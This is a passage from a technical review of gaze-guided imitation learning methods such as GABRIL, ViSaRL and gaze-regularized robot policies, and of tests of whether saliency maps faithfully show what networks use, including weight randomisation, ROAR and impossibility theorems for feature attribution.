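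The spots are large. For Atari, $\gamma$ is 15, presumably in pixels, on a frame 84 pixels wide, so a circle with that radius covers about 10% of the picture. A mask this coarse can separate the action from a symbol in the corner, but not the ball from a brick right next to it.

### Fitting the network to the mask

GABRIL then trains the encoder $\psi$ so that its activity resembles the mask. The function $\phi$ takes the absolute values of the last convolutional layer, averages them over the channels, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The full loss is

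$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{BC}+\frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\phi(\psi(o_i))-g_i\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $M$ the number of pixels in a mask. The weight $\lambda$ is 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving.

As described, this loss compares two maps with mismatched totals, because the softmax makes the activation map sum to 1, while the mask peaks at 1 and can sum to much more. For a three-cell mask of $(1,\,0.6,\,0.3)$, the closest possible map is about $(0.7,\,0.3,\,0)$, which leaves almost nothing for the third cell. Unless the code rescales the map, the loss favours the place with the strongest gaze over places with weaker gaze, including some that were deliberately added to the mask.

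### Why the proof doesn't cover the method

Banayeeanzade and colleagues motivate this loss with a proposition. It concerns two kinds of factors behind an image: causal ones, such as the traffic light, and confounding ones, such as the brake indicator on the dashboard. A policy is robust if changing the confounders, with the causal factors held fixed, leaves the distribution of its actions the same. The proposition says that the policy is robust under two conditions:

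1. Changing the confounders doesn't change where the expert looks.
2. The function $\phi$ reproduces the gaze map exactly, $g=\phi(\psi(o))$, and is invertible.

If $\phi$ is invertible, the features are $\psi(o)=\phi^{-1}(g)$. The rest of the network, $f$, turns features into actions, so the action is $f(\phi^{-1}(g))$ and depends on the image only through the gaze map $g$. Under the first condition, the confounders don't affect the gaze map, so they can't affect the action either.

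The first condition fails whenever a confounder draws the driver's gaze, as a dashboard light is likely to do when it comes on. The second condition is worse, because a policy that satisfied it would often be useless. If a driver looks at a traffic light in the same way whether it is red or green, the gaze map is the same in both cases, so an invertible $\phi$ implies the same features and the same action. The policy would be robust to the dashboard light but could not respond to the colour of the traffic light.

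Banayeeanzade and colleagues recognise that the encoder must hold more than the gaze map, so they drop invertibility in practice. The $\phi$ they use averages over channels, which discards most of the information. If two channels have activities of 3 and 1 at some location, $\phi$ gives the same value as for 1 and 3. The difference between those two patterns could encode anything, including the state of a confounder within the location's receptive field, and the policy can use it. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the method they trained, and the case for GABRIL depends on its experiments.

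### The Atari results

As in the work by de Haan and colleagues described earlier, the main test adds a confounder by displaying the previous action in the frame. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained eight models per method on each game, both with and without this confounder, and played 100 episodes with each model.

They also compared GABRIL with a method that uses no gaze. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced OREO, which first trains a separate network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Parts of the image that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. During behaviour cloning, OREO randomly selects half of the codes on average and switches off all the features wherever those codes appear. This removes the printed action from about half of the training images,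 so the policy has to learn to manage without it. On 27 confounded games, OREO raised the average score from 73% of the human level to 106%.

The table gives the average improvement over behaviour cloning on Banayeeanzade and colleagues' 15 games.

| Method | Use of gaze | Gaze map needed during play | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input channel | Yes | −11.8% | −1.4% |
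| Contrastive | Loss on blurred copies | No | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Coverage loss | Loss on activations | No | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | Second, masked input | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| GRIL | Second output | No | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Dropout away from gaze | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | None | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | Loss on activations | No | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with OREO | Loss on activations | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
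| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | Loss and dropout | Yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |

On the normal games, GABRIL only matches OREO, which needs no eye tracker. Gaze helps more clearly on the confounded games. The two methods also work well together, which suggests that they fix partly different problems.

The scores for each game show how uneven the gains are:

| Game | Cloning, normal | GABRIL, normal | Cloning, confounded | GABRIL, confounded |
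|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,395 | 1,576 | 1,002 | 1,149 |
| Assault | 985 | 951 | 730 | 773 |
| Asterix | 645 | 702 | 514 | 690 |
| Breakout | 6.8 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Chopper Command | 3,046 | 3,313 | 2,270 | 2,759 |
| Demon Attack | 734 | 1,123 | 263 | 437 |
| Enduro | 319 | 315 | 291 | 307 |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Frostbite | 1,652 | 1,888 | 991 | 1,602 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,959 | 1,995 | 1,435 | 1,637 |
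| Phoenix | 2,898 | 3,781 | 1,638 | 2,007 |
| Q*bert | 8,646 | 9,306 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 12,759 | 9,177 | 9,166 |
| Seaquest | 506 | 675 | 406 | 568 |
| Up'n Down | 5,662 | 6,258 | 4,270 | 4,274 |

GABRIL beats behaviour cloning on 12 of the 15 normal games and 14 of the 15 confounded ones, although the lead on Up'n Down is negligible. An agent that completely ignored the confounder, the printed action, should score about as well with it as without it, so beating behaviour cloning on a confounded game isn't enough to show that an agent ignores it.

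By that standard, GABRIL solves only a modest part of the problem. Averaged over the games, behaviour cloning keeps 70% of its normal score when the confounder is present and GABRIL keeps 78%, so gaze removes roughly a quarter of the drop. In Demon Attack, GABRIL still loses 61% of its score, compared with 64% for behaviour cloning. Saran and colleagues ran a similar test with the coverage loss, and the confounder lowered their agents' scores by 34% on average, compared with 48% for behaviour cloning.

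### What the 179% means

Banayeeanzade and colleagues' main claim is that GABRIL's improvement over behaviour cloning is around 179% more than that of other methods in Atari, and 76% more in driving. These percentages compare improvements, not scores, so the Atari figure does not mean that GABRIL's scores are almost three times as high as those of other methods.

The GABRIL paper doesn't explain how it arrives at 179%, but the figure probably comes from its results table. GABRIL combined with gaze-modulated dropout gains 22.7% on normal games and 32.7% on confounded ones, while the best rival gains 13.0% and 17.9%. The sum of the first pair is 1.79 times the sum of the second. If that is the source, the improvement is 179% *of* the best rival's, or 79% more. The figure is also for the combination, not for GABRIL alone.

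The difference in scores is even smaller. If behaviour cloning scores 100 on the confounded games, the best rival scores about 118 and the best combination about 133, which is 13% higher than the rival. The result is respectable, but the headline claim is inflated.

The driving test used the 10 tasks, out of 44 in a CARLA benchmark, that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion. A person drove each one 20 times. GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning's driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. Contrastive gaze training came second, although it had almost no effect in Atari. The test used only one trained model per method, so it isn't clear how much of the ranking would hold in a second run.

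Gaze data may not need to cover every demonstration. In Seaquest and Demon Attack, GABRIL still performed reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data. This would let researchers add a small amount of gaze data to a large existing set of recordings.

### ViSaRL and a handful of clicks

ViSaRL needs even less human data. An annotator marks a few frames, and a saliency predictor learns from these to mark the rest. Liang and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 annotated frames and saw little difference in the predicted maps, although the average error fell from 0.0086 to 0.0020. They also tried a predictor trained on ordinary photographs, without annotations from the task. It reliably detected the robot arm, the most prominent object in view, but missed the drawer handle the robot was supposed to pull.

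The predicted map then becomes part of the agent's input, both in training and afterwards. Liang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on four simulated robot tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World. These are the success rates with a convolutional encoder, over three training runs:

| Task | Plain image | Map only | Image multiplied by map | Image with map as extra channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
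| Reach | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Open drawer | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Turn on tap | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Open door | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Adding the saliency map to the image as an extra input channel helps training, but using the same map to mask the image seems to hurt it. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because masked images look too similar for the encoder to tell apart.

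There are two other likely reasons. First, multiplication mixes up brightness and importance, since a value of 0.4 could be a pixel of brightness 0.8 with a saliency of 0.5, or a pixel of brightness 0.4 with a saliency of 1. Second, if the predictor misses the drawer handle, masking removes the handle from the image, and training can't recover it. An extra channel leaves the handle in the image, so the encoder can still detect it.

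The saliency values vary continuously, so this wasn't a hard mask of zeros and ones. A hard mask makes the second problem worse, because it turns every pixel below the threshold completely black. SGQN avoids the problem by using its mask only inside a loss, and MaDi largely avoids it because it trains its mask using the reward.

Masking's average of 0.36 has an error of 0.08, and the plain image's 0.46 has an error of 0.11, so the two might not really differ. This comparison therefore doesn't show that masking is harmful in general. The gap between 0.36 for masking and 0.58 for the extra channel is much more convincing.

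Liang and colleagues pretrained a transformer encoder to fill in missing patches of images and maps. With this encoder, success rose from 0.48 with plain images to 0.65 with maps. The average was still 0.57 when the encoder saw maps only in pretraining, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on having a map at test time. Using depth or surface orientation as the extra input didn't help, which rules out the idea that any extra input channel would improve results.

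They then trained a real robot arm by behaviour cloning, with 10 demonstrations and 10 annotated frames per task, and ran 10 trials of each:

| Task | Plain image | With saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up apple | 6 | 8 |
| Pick up red block | 4 | 7 |
| Put bread on plate | 3 | 6 |
| Put apple in bowl | 1 | 6 |
| Total out of 40 | 14 | 27 |

The difference on any one task could easily be luck, but if the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the total less than 1% of the time.

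ViSaRL did worse than plain behaviour cloning in the Atari comparison. Bıyık worked on both projects, so a careless rerun by a rival lab doesn't explain the result. The cause may be that a player's gaze partly reveals the next action. A policy trained on recorded gaze can learn to infer the action from the gaze map, and then it performs worse when it has to play with a predicted map. ViSaRL's robot experiments used predicted maps in both training and deployment, so they wouldn't have this problem. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

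### Gaze for vision-language-action models

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) applies a gaze loss to much larger robot policies. An existing network that predicts where people look in first-person videos supplied a heatmap for every frame of the robot data, so training used no recorded gaze.

The robot policy divides each image into a grid of patches, for example 16 by 16. Its last vision-language layer has attention weights $S$ that link the written instruction to each patch. Pani and Yang average the gaze heatmap over nearby frames, convert it into a distribution $G$ over the same patches, and add $\lambda D_{KL}(G\,\|\,S)$ to the training loss. This is the same divergence as in the coverage loss, applied to attention weights instead of convolutional activity. The robot needs no gaze input after training.

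With this method, the average success rate of a policy called Pi-0 rose from 82.0% to 90.8% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. With another policy, OpenVLA, it rose from 68.5% to 74.2%. On a real robot, success rates rose from 32% to 44% for putting a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for putting several cups in a container.

The gains were uneven across tasks. On the ten tasks that test spatial instructions, gaze raised the average success rate by 9.6 points, but about half of this came from a single task, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Success fell on two other tasks, from 100% to 91.3% and from 80% to 73.3%.

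The weight of the gaze loss makes an enormous difference:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| No gaze loss | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 41.6% |

Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works best as weak guidance. That is plausible, but a weight of 10 might overwhelm the loss for choosing the right action, and then even perfect attention labels would hurt training. The result for a weight of 0.01 is more worrying because it means a moderately wrong setting can eliminate the whole benefit.

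It's also unclear whether human gaze is what helps. To validate the synthetic heatmaps, Pani and Yang tracked the eyes of people watching videos of the simulated tasks and found a 68.6% overlap for the 32 most-viewed patches, but these people were watching the robot rather than controlling it. The study lacks an obvious control, a heatmap that highlights the gripper and the nearest object without using any human data. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from concentrated attention and not from anything special about gaze. Saran and colleagues ran a similar control in Atari, replacing gaze with a map of moving pixels, and found that it helped, but less than gaze did.

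Other robot researchers use gaze as a command instead of a training label. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), a person looks at the object they want, and the system finds the same object in the robot's camera view and passes its location to the policy. This approach doesn't depend on whether gaze reveals what matters for a decision, because the person is using their eyes to point. The tests covered 16 tasks on a humanoid robot.

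### When gaze is the wrong label

People see sharply only in the central one or two degrees of their visual field. On the screen used for AGIL, a circle two degrees across covers about 0.25% of the picture. Players also respond to things outside that circle, and an eye tracker can't record this. Saran and colleagues therefore treat gaze as a sufficient but not necessary sign that something matters. In Breakout, they found that a well-trained reinforcement learning agent used more of the screen than the human gaze map covered.

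Memory causes a similar problem. A driver might check a side road, see that it is empty, and rely on that for the next few seconds. GABRIL's mask includes gaze points from earlier frames for this reason, but their weight decays quickly. In Atari, a gaze point from ten frames ago has a weight of $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03, and ten frames last one second at most. Anything the player checked two seconds ago has practically disappeared from the mask, so the loss pushes the network's activity away from an object that the player may still be relying on.

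Gaze isn't always a sufficient sign of importance either. People look at things just because they are bright or new, and sometimes they look at the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Freeway in their work on Atari-HEAD. Playing at full speed, a player watches a red car while a pink car approaches, and 205 milliseconds later the pink car hits the player's chicken. A gaze mask for that frame would mark the red car as important and leave out the pink one. Pausing the game and discarding bad episodes both make such mistakes rarer, but neither is practical for large amounts of real driving.

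People also differ in where they look. When Zhang and colleagues trained AGIL's gaze predictor on one player and tested it on another, its average correlation with the real gaze fell from 0.478 to 0.387. The largest drop was 0.419, in Breakout. If two players look at different places and both play well, neither gaze map can be the only correct target.

Finally, a gaze mask filters an image by location, so it can miss misleading cues that aren't tied to one. An agent that sees several frames can infer its previous action from how the scene has moved and then repeat it, which researchers call the copycat problem. That movement may be visible on the car or road the expert is watching, so a mask would keep it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL is not designed to address this problem.

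## Do saliency maps show what the agent really uses?

A map from an attribution method can be wrong about the network because it is supposed to describe it, unlike a gaze map, which only records where a person looked. An attribution map is faithful if it matches the network's actual reliance on the pixels, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to matter. Anyone can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment.

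A map can look plausible without showing what the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an image classifier's saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a routine that marks sharp changes in brightness, and some of the pictures looked strikingly similar. An edge map of a bird is plausible because it highlights the bird's outline, which is where a person would expect a bird classifier to look. But the edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so its map would be the same for a network that recognises birds and for one that gives every image the same answer.

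Bertoin and colleagues compared their agents' maps by eye, which provides evidence of the maps' plausibility. SGQN's attributions fell on the body while those of other agents spilled into the background, and the researchers took this as a sign that SGQN would generalise better.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test of faithfulness. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. A map that describes what the network has learnt should change a lot as those weights are lost. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, they did this in 17 stages.

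The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which SGQN uses for its masks, failed because its maps did not change no matter how much of the network was random. This was true for every architecture and dataset tested.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird in the picture remained recognisable in the maps for several more stages. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is.

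In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks do no better than chance on new images. Their guided backpropagation maps looked different from those of a properly trained network, but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. A person who saw only such a map would have little reason to suspect that the network couldn't recognise digits.

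### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced the problem to the rule that discards negative signals on the way back. A toy network with two pixels (not from their paper) is enough to reproduce it:

$$Q=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

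The terms cancel, so $Q$ is zero for every image. For the image $(1,\,0)$, with one white pixel and one black, all four units are active and the plain gradient is correctly $(0,\,0)$. Guided backpropagation drops the two units with a minus sign and adds the gradients of the other two, giving $(1,\,1)+(1,\,-1)=(2,\,0)$. Its map highlights the white pixel, even though neither pixel affects $Q$.

Nie and colleagues prove a general version for a small convolutional network with random weights. Let $y$ be a patch of the image and $w$ a random filter whose entries have standard deviation $c$. The filter responds only if it points roughly the same way as the patch, so the filters that respond look like the patch on average:

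$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}_{w\cdot y>0}\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

In the plain gradient, each filter also gets a random output weight, positive or negative, so the patch averages out to noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, so the patch remains. With enough filters, the map approximates the input image, whichever output it is supposed to explain.

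The argument for trained networks is looser. Their filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the map reproduces only part of the image. Nie and colleagues argue that the backward signals from different units in the first fully connected layer are nearly the same, which would make the map nearly the same for every class. Their evidence for this similarity is thin because they show the weights of only two units in VGG-16, another image classifier.

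The experiments support the conclusion, though. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 photographs, and the plain gradient's maps differed far more than guided backpropagation's. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The plain gradient's map changed significantly, while guided backpropagation's hardly changed. When they kept the trained convolutional layers but gave the later layers random weights, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map as for the fully trained network.

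SGQN's critic has a similar layout. If the result carries over, its maps mostly show which parts of the image the encoder passes on, and little about how the critic uses them. The maps would also be much the same for every action. Randomising only the layers after the encoder in a trained SGQN agent could test this.

The theorem also complicates Bertoin and colleagues' account of SGQN's early training, which describes the first masks as pixels scattered evenly over the image. That description fits the plain gradient, which is noise in an untrained network. But if guided backpropagation on random weights reproduces the image, the top 5% of scores should tend to fall in the brightest parts of the frame. SGQN's network may have too few filters to reconstruct the image well, in which case the description could still be roughly right.

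### A fairer test for guided backpropagation?

The weight test is also flawed. If a photograph shows one object against a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the object, so the similarity provides little evidence about the method.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit, a second learns to name the shape, and a third keeps its random weights. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test. Their maps for the trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from their maps for the random network.

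This doesn't necessarily contradict Nie and colleagues. A network trained to name digits can learn filters that discard the shapes, and guided backpropagation would show that. But it is bad at distinguishing between several outputs of the same network. For SGQN, the two-object test is arguably closer to the agent's situation, since the body and the scenery are both in view and only one of them matters. So guided backpropagation might distinguish a good encoder from a bad one and still be a poor guide to what the Q-value depends on.

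This may also explain why Sun and colleagues found almost the same overlap with the body for SGQN and SVEA. Their description leaves unclear whether they used guided backpropagation to make the maps. If they did, the two critics could work differently and still produce similar maps.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

With an agent, researchers can test a claim by changing the game itself. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps, and found 46 claims about what an agent was doing in 11 papers. All 46 treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

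Atrey and colleagues propose that a claim based on a saliency map should name the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learnt about them, and the resulting behaviour. They then change the objects and check whether the map and the behaviour change as predicted. For this they use ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object, so every altered frame could occur in the game. Blurring or greying out pixels creates frames that no state of the game would produce, and the network's response to them may mean very little.

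They ran three case studies, on agents trained with an actor-critic algorithm, and used gradient, blur and object-removal maps in each.

The Breakout study tested the well-known claim that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The agent's saliency map highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had learnt about tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways. Instead, the highlight faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right. Shifting the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the pattern.

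In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. This suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was at most 0.274.

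The last study, also in Amidar, tested the impression that enemies near the player are more salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship was negligible. Moving the enemies closer or further away made no difference either, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039 for the five enemies.

None of the three explanations held up as stated. But the studies tested what people concluded from the maps, which is a bit different from testing the maps. A faithful map of an agent that had only learnt to use tunnels on the right would behave just like the Breakout map. In the Amidar score study, the map correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with the score hurt the agent, but it couldn't show how the agent used it. We also can't estimate how often such claims fail in general from three hand-picked claims in two games.

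### Deleting pixels

The most direct test of a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see how far performance falls, as Ismail and colleagues did with handwritten digits. However, performance might fall because the deletion leaves holes in the image, rather than because it removes information the model needs.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on the modified images, repeating the training five times for each setting. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy means that the deleted pixels contained information that the rest of the image did not.

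If accuracy doesn't fall, the map may have picked useless pixels, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information. ROAR can't distinguish between these cases, and images contain a lot of duplicate information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small colour photographs. With guided backpropagation or integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. Guided backpropagation's poor result may be partly due to its scattered map, because removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours with similar information, while removing pixels according to a smooth map like Grad-CAM's takes out whole regions. Smoothing the map of another method in the same study improved its result to about Grad-CAM's level.

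Retraining also creates a new problem. Suppose a map of a handwritten 3 marks exactly the strokes of the 3. Deleting them leaves a hole in the shape of a 3, and the new network can learn to recognize the digit from the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a very low score even though it is correct. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that this leak of information through the shape of the deleted region strongly affects the results of removal tests. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label, which is the brake light problem within the test itself.

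Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole's outline hard to see. It skips the retraining and saves up to 99% of the computing time. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD still favour blurry maps.

A deletion test without retraining would also be unfair for comparing SGQN with SVEA. SGQN's consistency loss requires its critic to process blacked-out frames throughout training, while SVEA's critic never receives them. SGQN could therefore be less affected by deleted pixels even if its map is no more faithful.

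### What the impossibility theorem rules out

All these tests might be fixable in principle. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked instead whether some popular methods could work at all. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline.
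- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the score that its own function would give it.

Integrated gradients has both, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on averaging over subsets of the inputs.

The theorem concerns a local question, such as whether the output responds to small changes in one pixel. It requires the baseline to include values outside that small range, as a black image normally does. It also requires a class of networks that can behave in any given way near the image and as a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

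One pixel is enough to see why the methods fail. Suppose its brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black. Completeness fixes its score at $f(0.8)-f(0)$, whatever happens in between. Now compare

$$f_A(x)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_B(x)=|1-2.5x|.$$

Both functions equal 1 at $x=0$ and at $x=0.8$, so the pixel's score is zero in both cases. The score therefore can't distinguish $f_A$, which ignores the pixel, from $f_B$, which rises from 1 to 1.25 if the brightness goes up by just 0.1.

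Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two local behaviours there is such a pair of networks, and that the same holds for images with many pixels. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a network ignores a pixel or responds to it. Let the specificity be the guaranteed chance of being right when the network ignores it, and the sensitivity the guaranteed chance when it responds. Then

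$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it does as well as the score can be guaranteed to do.

This is a worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for real networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for the very simple functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the score's sign does not match the direction of the effect at least a quarter of the time.

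In saliency-guided training, the theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which isn't complete. In the four-pixel example, its scores add up to 5.5, but $Q$ for the image and $Q$ for the black image differ by 2.1. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient answers the local question correctly if the changes are small enough, but a mask turns pixels black, which is usually not a small change.

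They also tested the methods on trained networks. For each of three sets of small images, they trained ten networks and used each method to predict whether changing a pixel by up to 10% of its range would have an unusually large effect on the output. Every method, including the plain gradient, performed close to random guessing. But I wouldn't expect single pixels to matter much to an image network, and agents need maps that find whole objects. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the image experiments only tested pixels one at a time.

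Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the input many times and recording the output. Their example tests whether a 5% change in a pixel can move the output by more than 1%, for a network whose output can't change faster than its input. By their formula, five random trials give a 92% chance of detecting this for one pixel. Ten pixels together require about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A narrower question takes much less computation. For example, checking whether an agent's action changes when a particular video replaces the sky takes two forward passes per frame.

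Later work has found similar limits under different conditions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions if a group of features is correlated, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with correlated features no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, $Q=2x_1$ and $Q=2x_2$ fit the training data equally well. A ranking that puts one pixel above the other and stays the same after retraining will be wrong about one of these critics. SGQN's mask depends on such a ranking, so which of two similar pixels makes the top 5% is weak evidence of which one the critic uses.

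### How the methods do on Atari agents

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tests five perturbation methods on deep Q-network agents trained on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. A deep Q-network estimates a Q-value for every available action.

Most of the methods passed the weight randomisation test. The exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. Replacing the blur with black patches didn't help, but measuring the change in only the chosen action's value, instead of in all the outputs, fixed the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism that the original score isn't specific to the chosen action.

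The other test runs deletion in reverse. It starts with a frame that is entirely black or entirely random noise, uncovers the pixels in the order given by the map, 84 at a time, and tracks the agent's output. A good map should bring the output back quickly. The output is either the Q-value or the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average prospects in that state. These are the average results for Frostbite over 1,000 frames, where higher is better:

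| Hidden pixels | Output | Random map | Black patches | Blur | SARFA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Q-value | 0.51 | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 |
| Black | Advantage | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Noise | Q-value | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Noise | Advantage | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With black as the filler, the map made with black patches scores best for the Q-value, and SARFA scores best for the advantage. The fifth method, LIME, hides whole segments of the image and comes close to black patches for the Q-value, with 5.12 in its best version. With noise as the filler, a random map beats both black patches and SARFA, and for the advantage it beats every method tested. These results came after a search through 4,918 combinations of settings to give the methods a fair chance. Making the maps with grey patches or noise instead raised their scores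 with noise as the filler, but lowered them to about the level of random maps with black as the filler.

So a map can be faithful to the effect of turning pixels black but useless for other changes to them. This matters for SGQN, which masks pixels with black during training but is tested with videos. The benchmark doesn't include gradient methods or continuous actions, so it can't show how good SGQN's own maps are.

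None of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected highlighted the on-screen score, while all the other methods regularly did. The score shows how well the game is going but is little help in deciding which way to move. Both kinds of map could be right, but only SARFA's are about the choice of action.

### A poor explanation can still be a good training target

Defenders of saliency-guided training can reasonably reply that a map doesn't have to be faithful to improve the agent's score in new scenes. SGQN's 748 points on "video hard" are rewards from the simulator, measured without a saliency map. Even a map that behaved much like an edge detector could help if the agent's body had stronger edges than the scenery.

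A mask evidently doesn't have to show what the agent really uses to be useful. PQDA scores higher than SGQN on the same benchmark, even though PQDA's masks contain no information about the critic.

But accepting this reply means giving up part of the original explanation, which is that SGQN finds the pixels that decide the Q-value and makes the agent depend on them more. If the maps mainly reproduce whatever the encoder lets through, SGQN may work more like a rough segmentation method that happens to use gradients.

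It also undercuts the claim that SGQN is "interpretable by design", since a saliency map explains a decision only if it shows what the agent actually used. Someone deciding whether to trust a robot in an unfamiliar room can see the map but doesn't know what returns the robot will get there. A map that highlights the robot's own arm would look plausible and reassure them, whether or not the arm influenced the decision.

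## Can training correct the map without correcting the agent?

A saliency map can misdescribe a trained network. The problem gets harder when the map is also a training target, because training then pushes the network towards a good-looking map. Suppose the loss goes up whenever the map highlights the background. The network can lower that loss by ignoring the background or by using it in a way that the attribution method doesn't detect, and the map looks equally clean in both cases.

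The experiments in this section used image classifiers, not agents. They show what can go wrong when a saliency map becomes part of the training objective, but not how often this happens in driving or robot policies.

### Penalising the gradient

The simplest way to put a map into the objective comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the pixels that shouldn't matter, and the loss penalises the network's gradient at those pixels. With $A_{nd}=1$ if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, the added term is

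$$\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $x_{nd}$ is the pixel's brightness and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradient on irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging it on relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

"Right for the Right Reasons" tested a penalty on input gradients using Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, while the same network reached 96% on digits without squares. When the penalty was applied to the squares, the network did as well on the decoy test as on normal digits. A gradient penalty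 can therefore change which parts of an image a network uses, not just how its saliency map looks.

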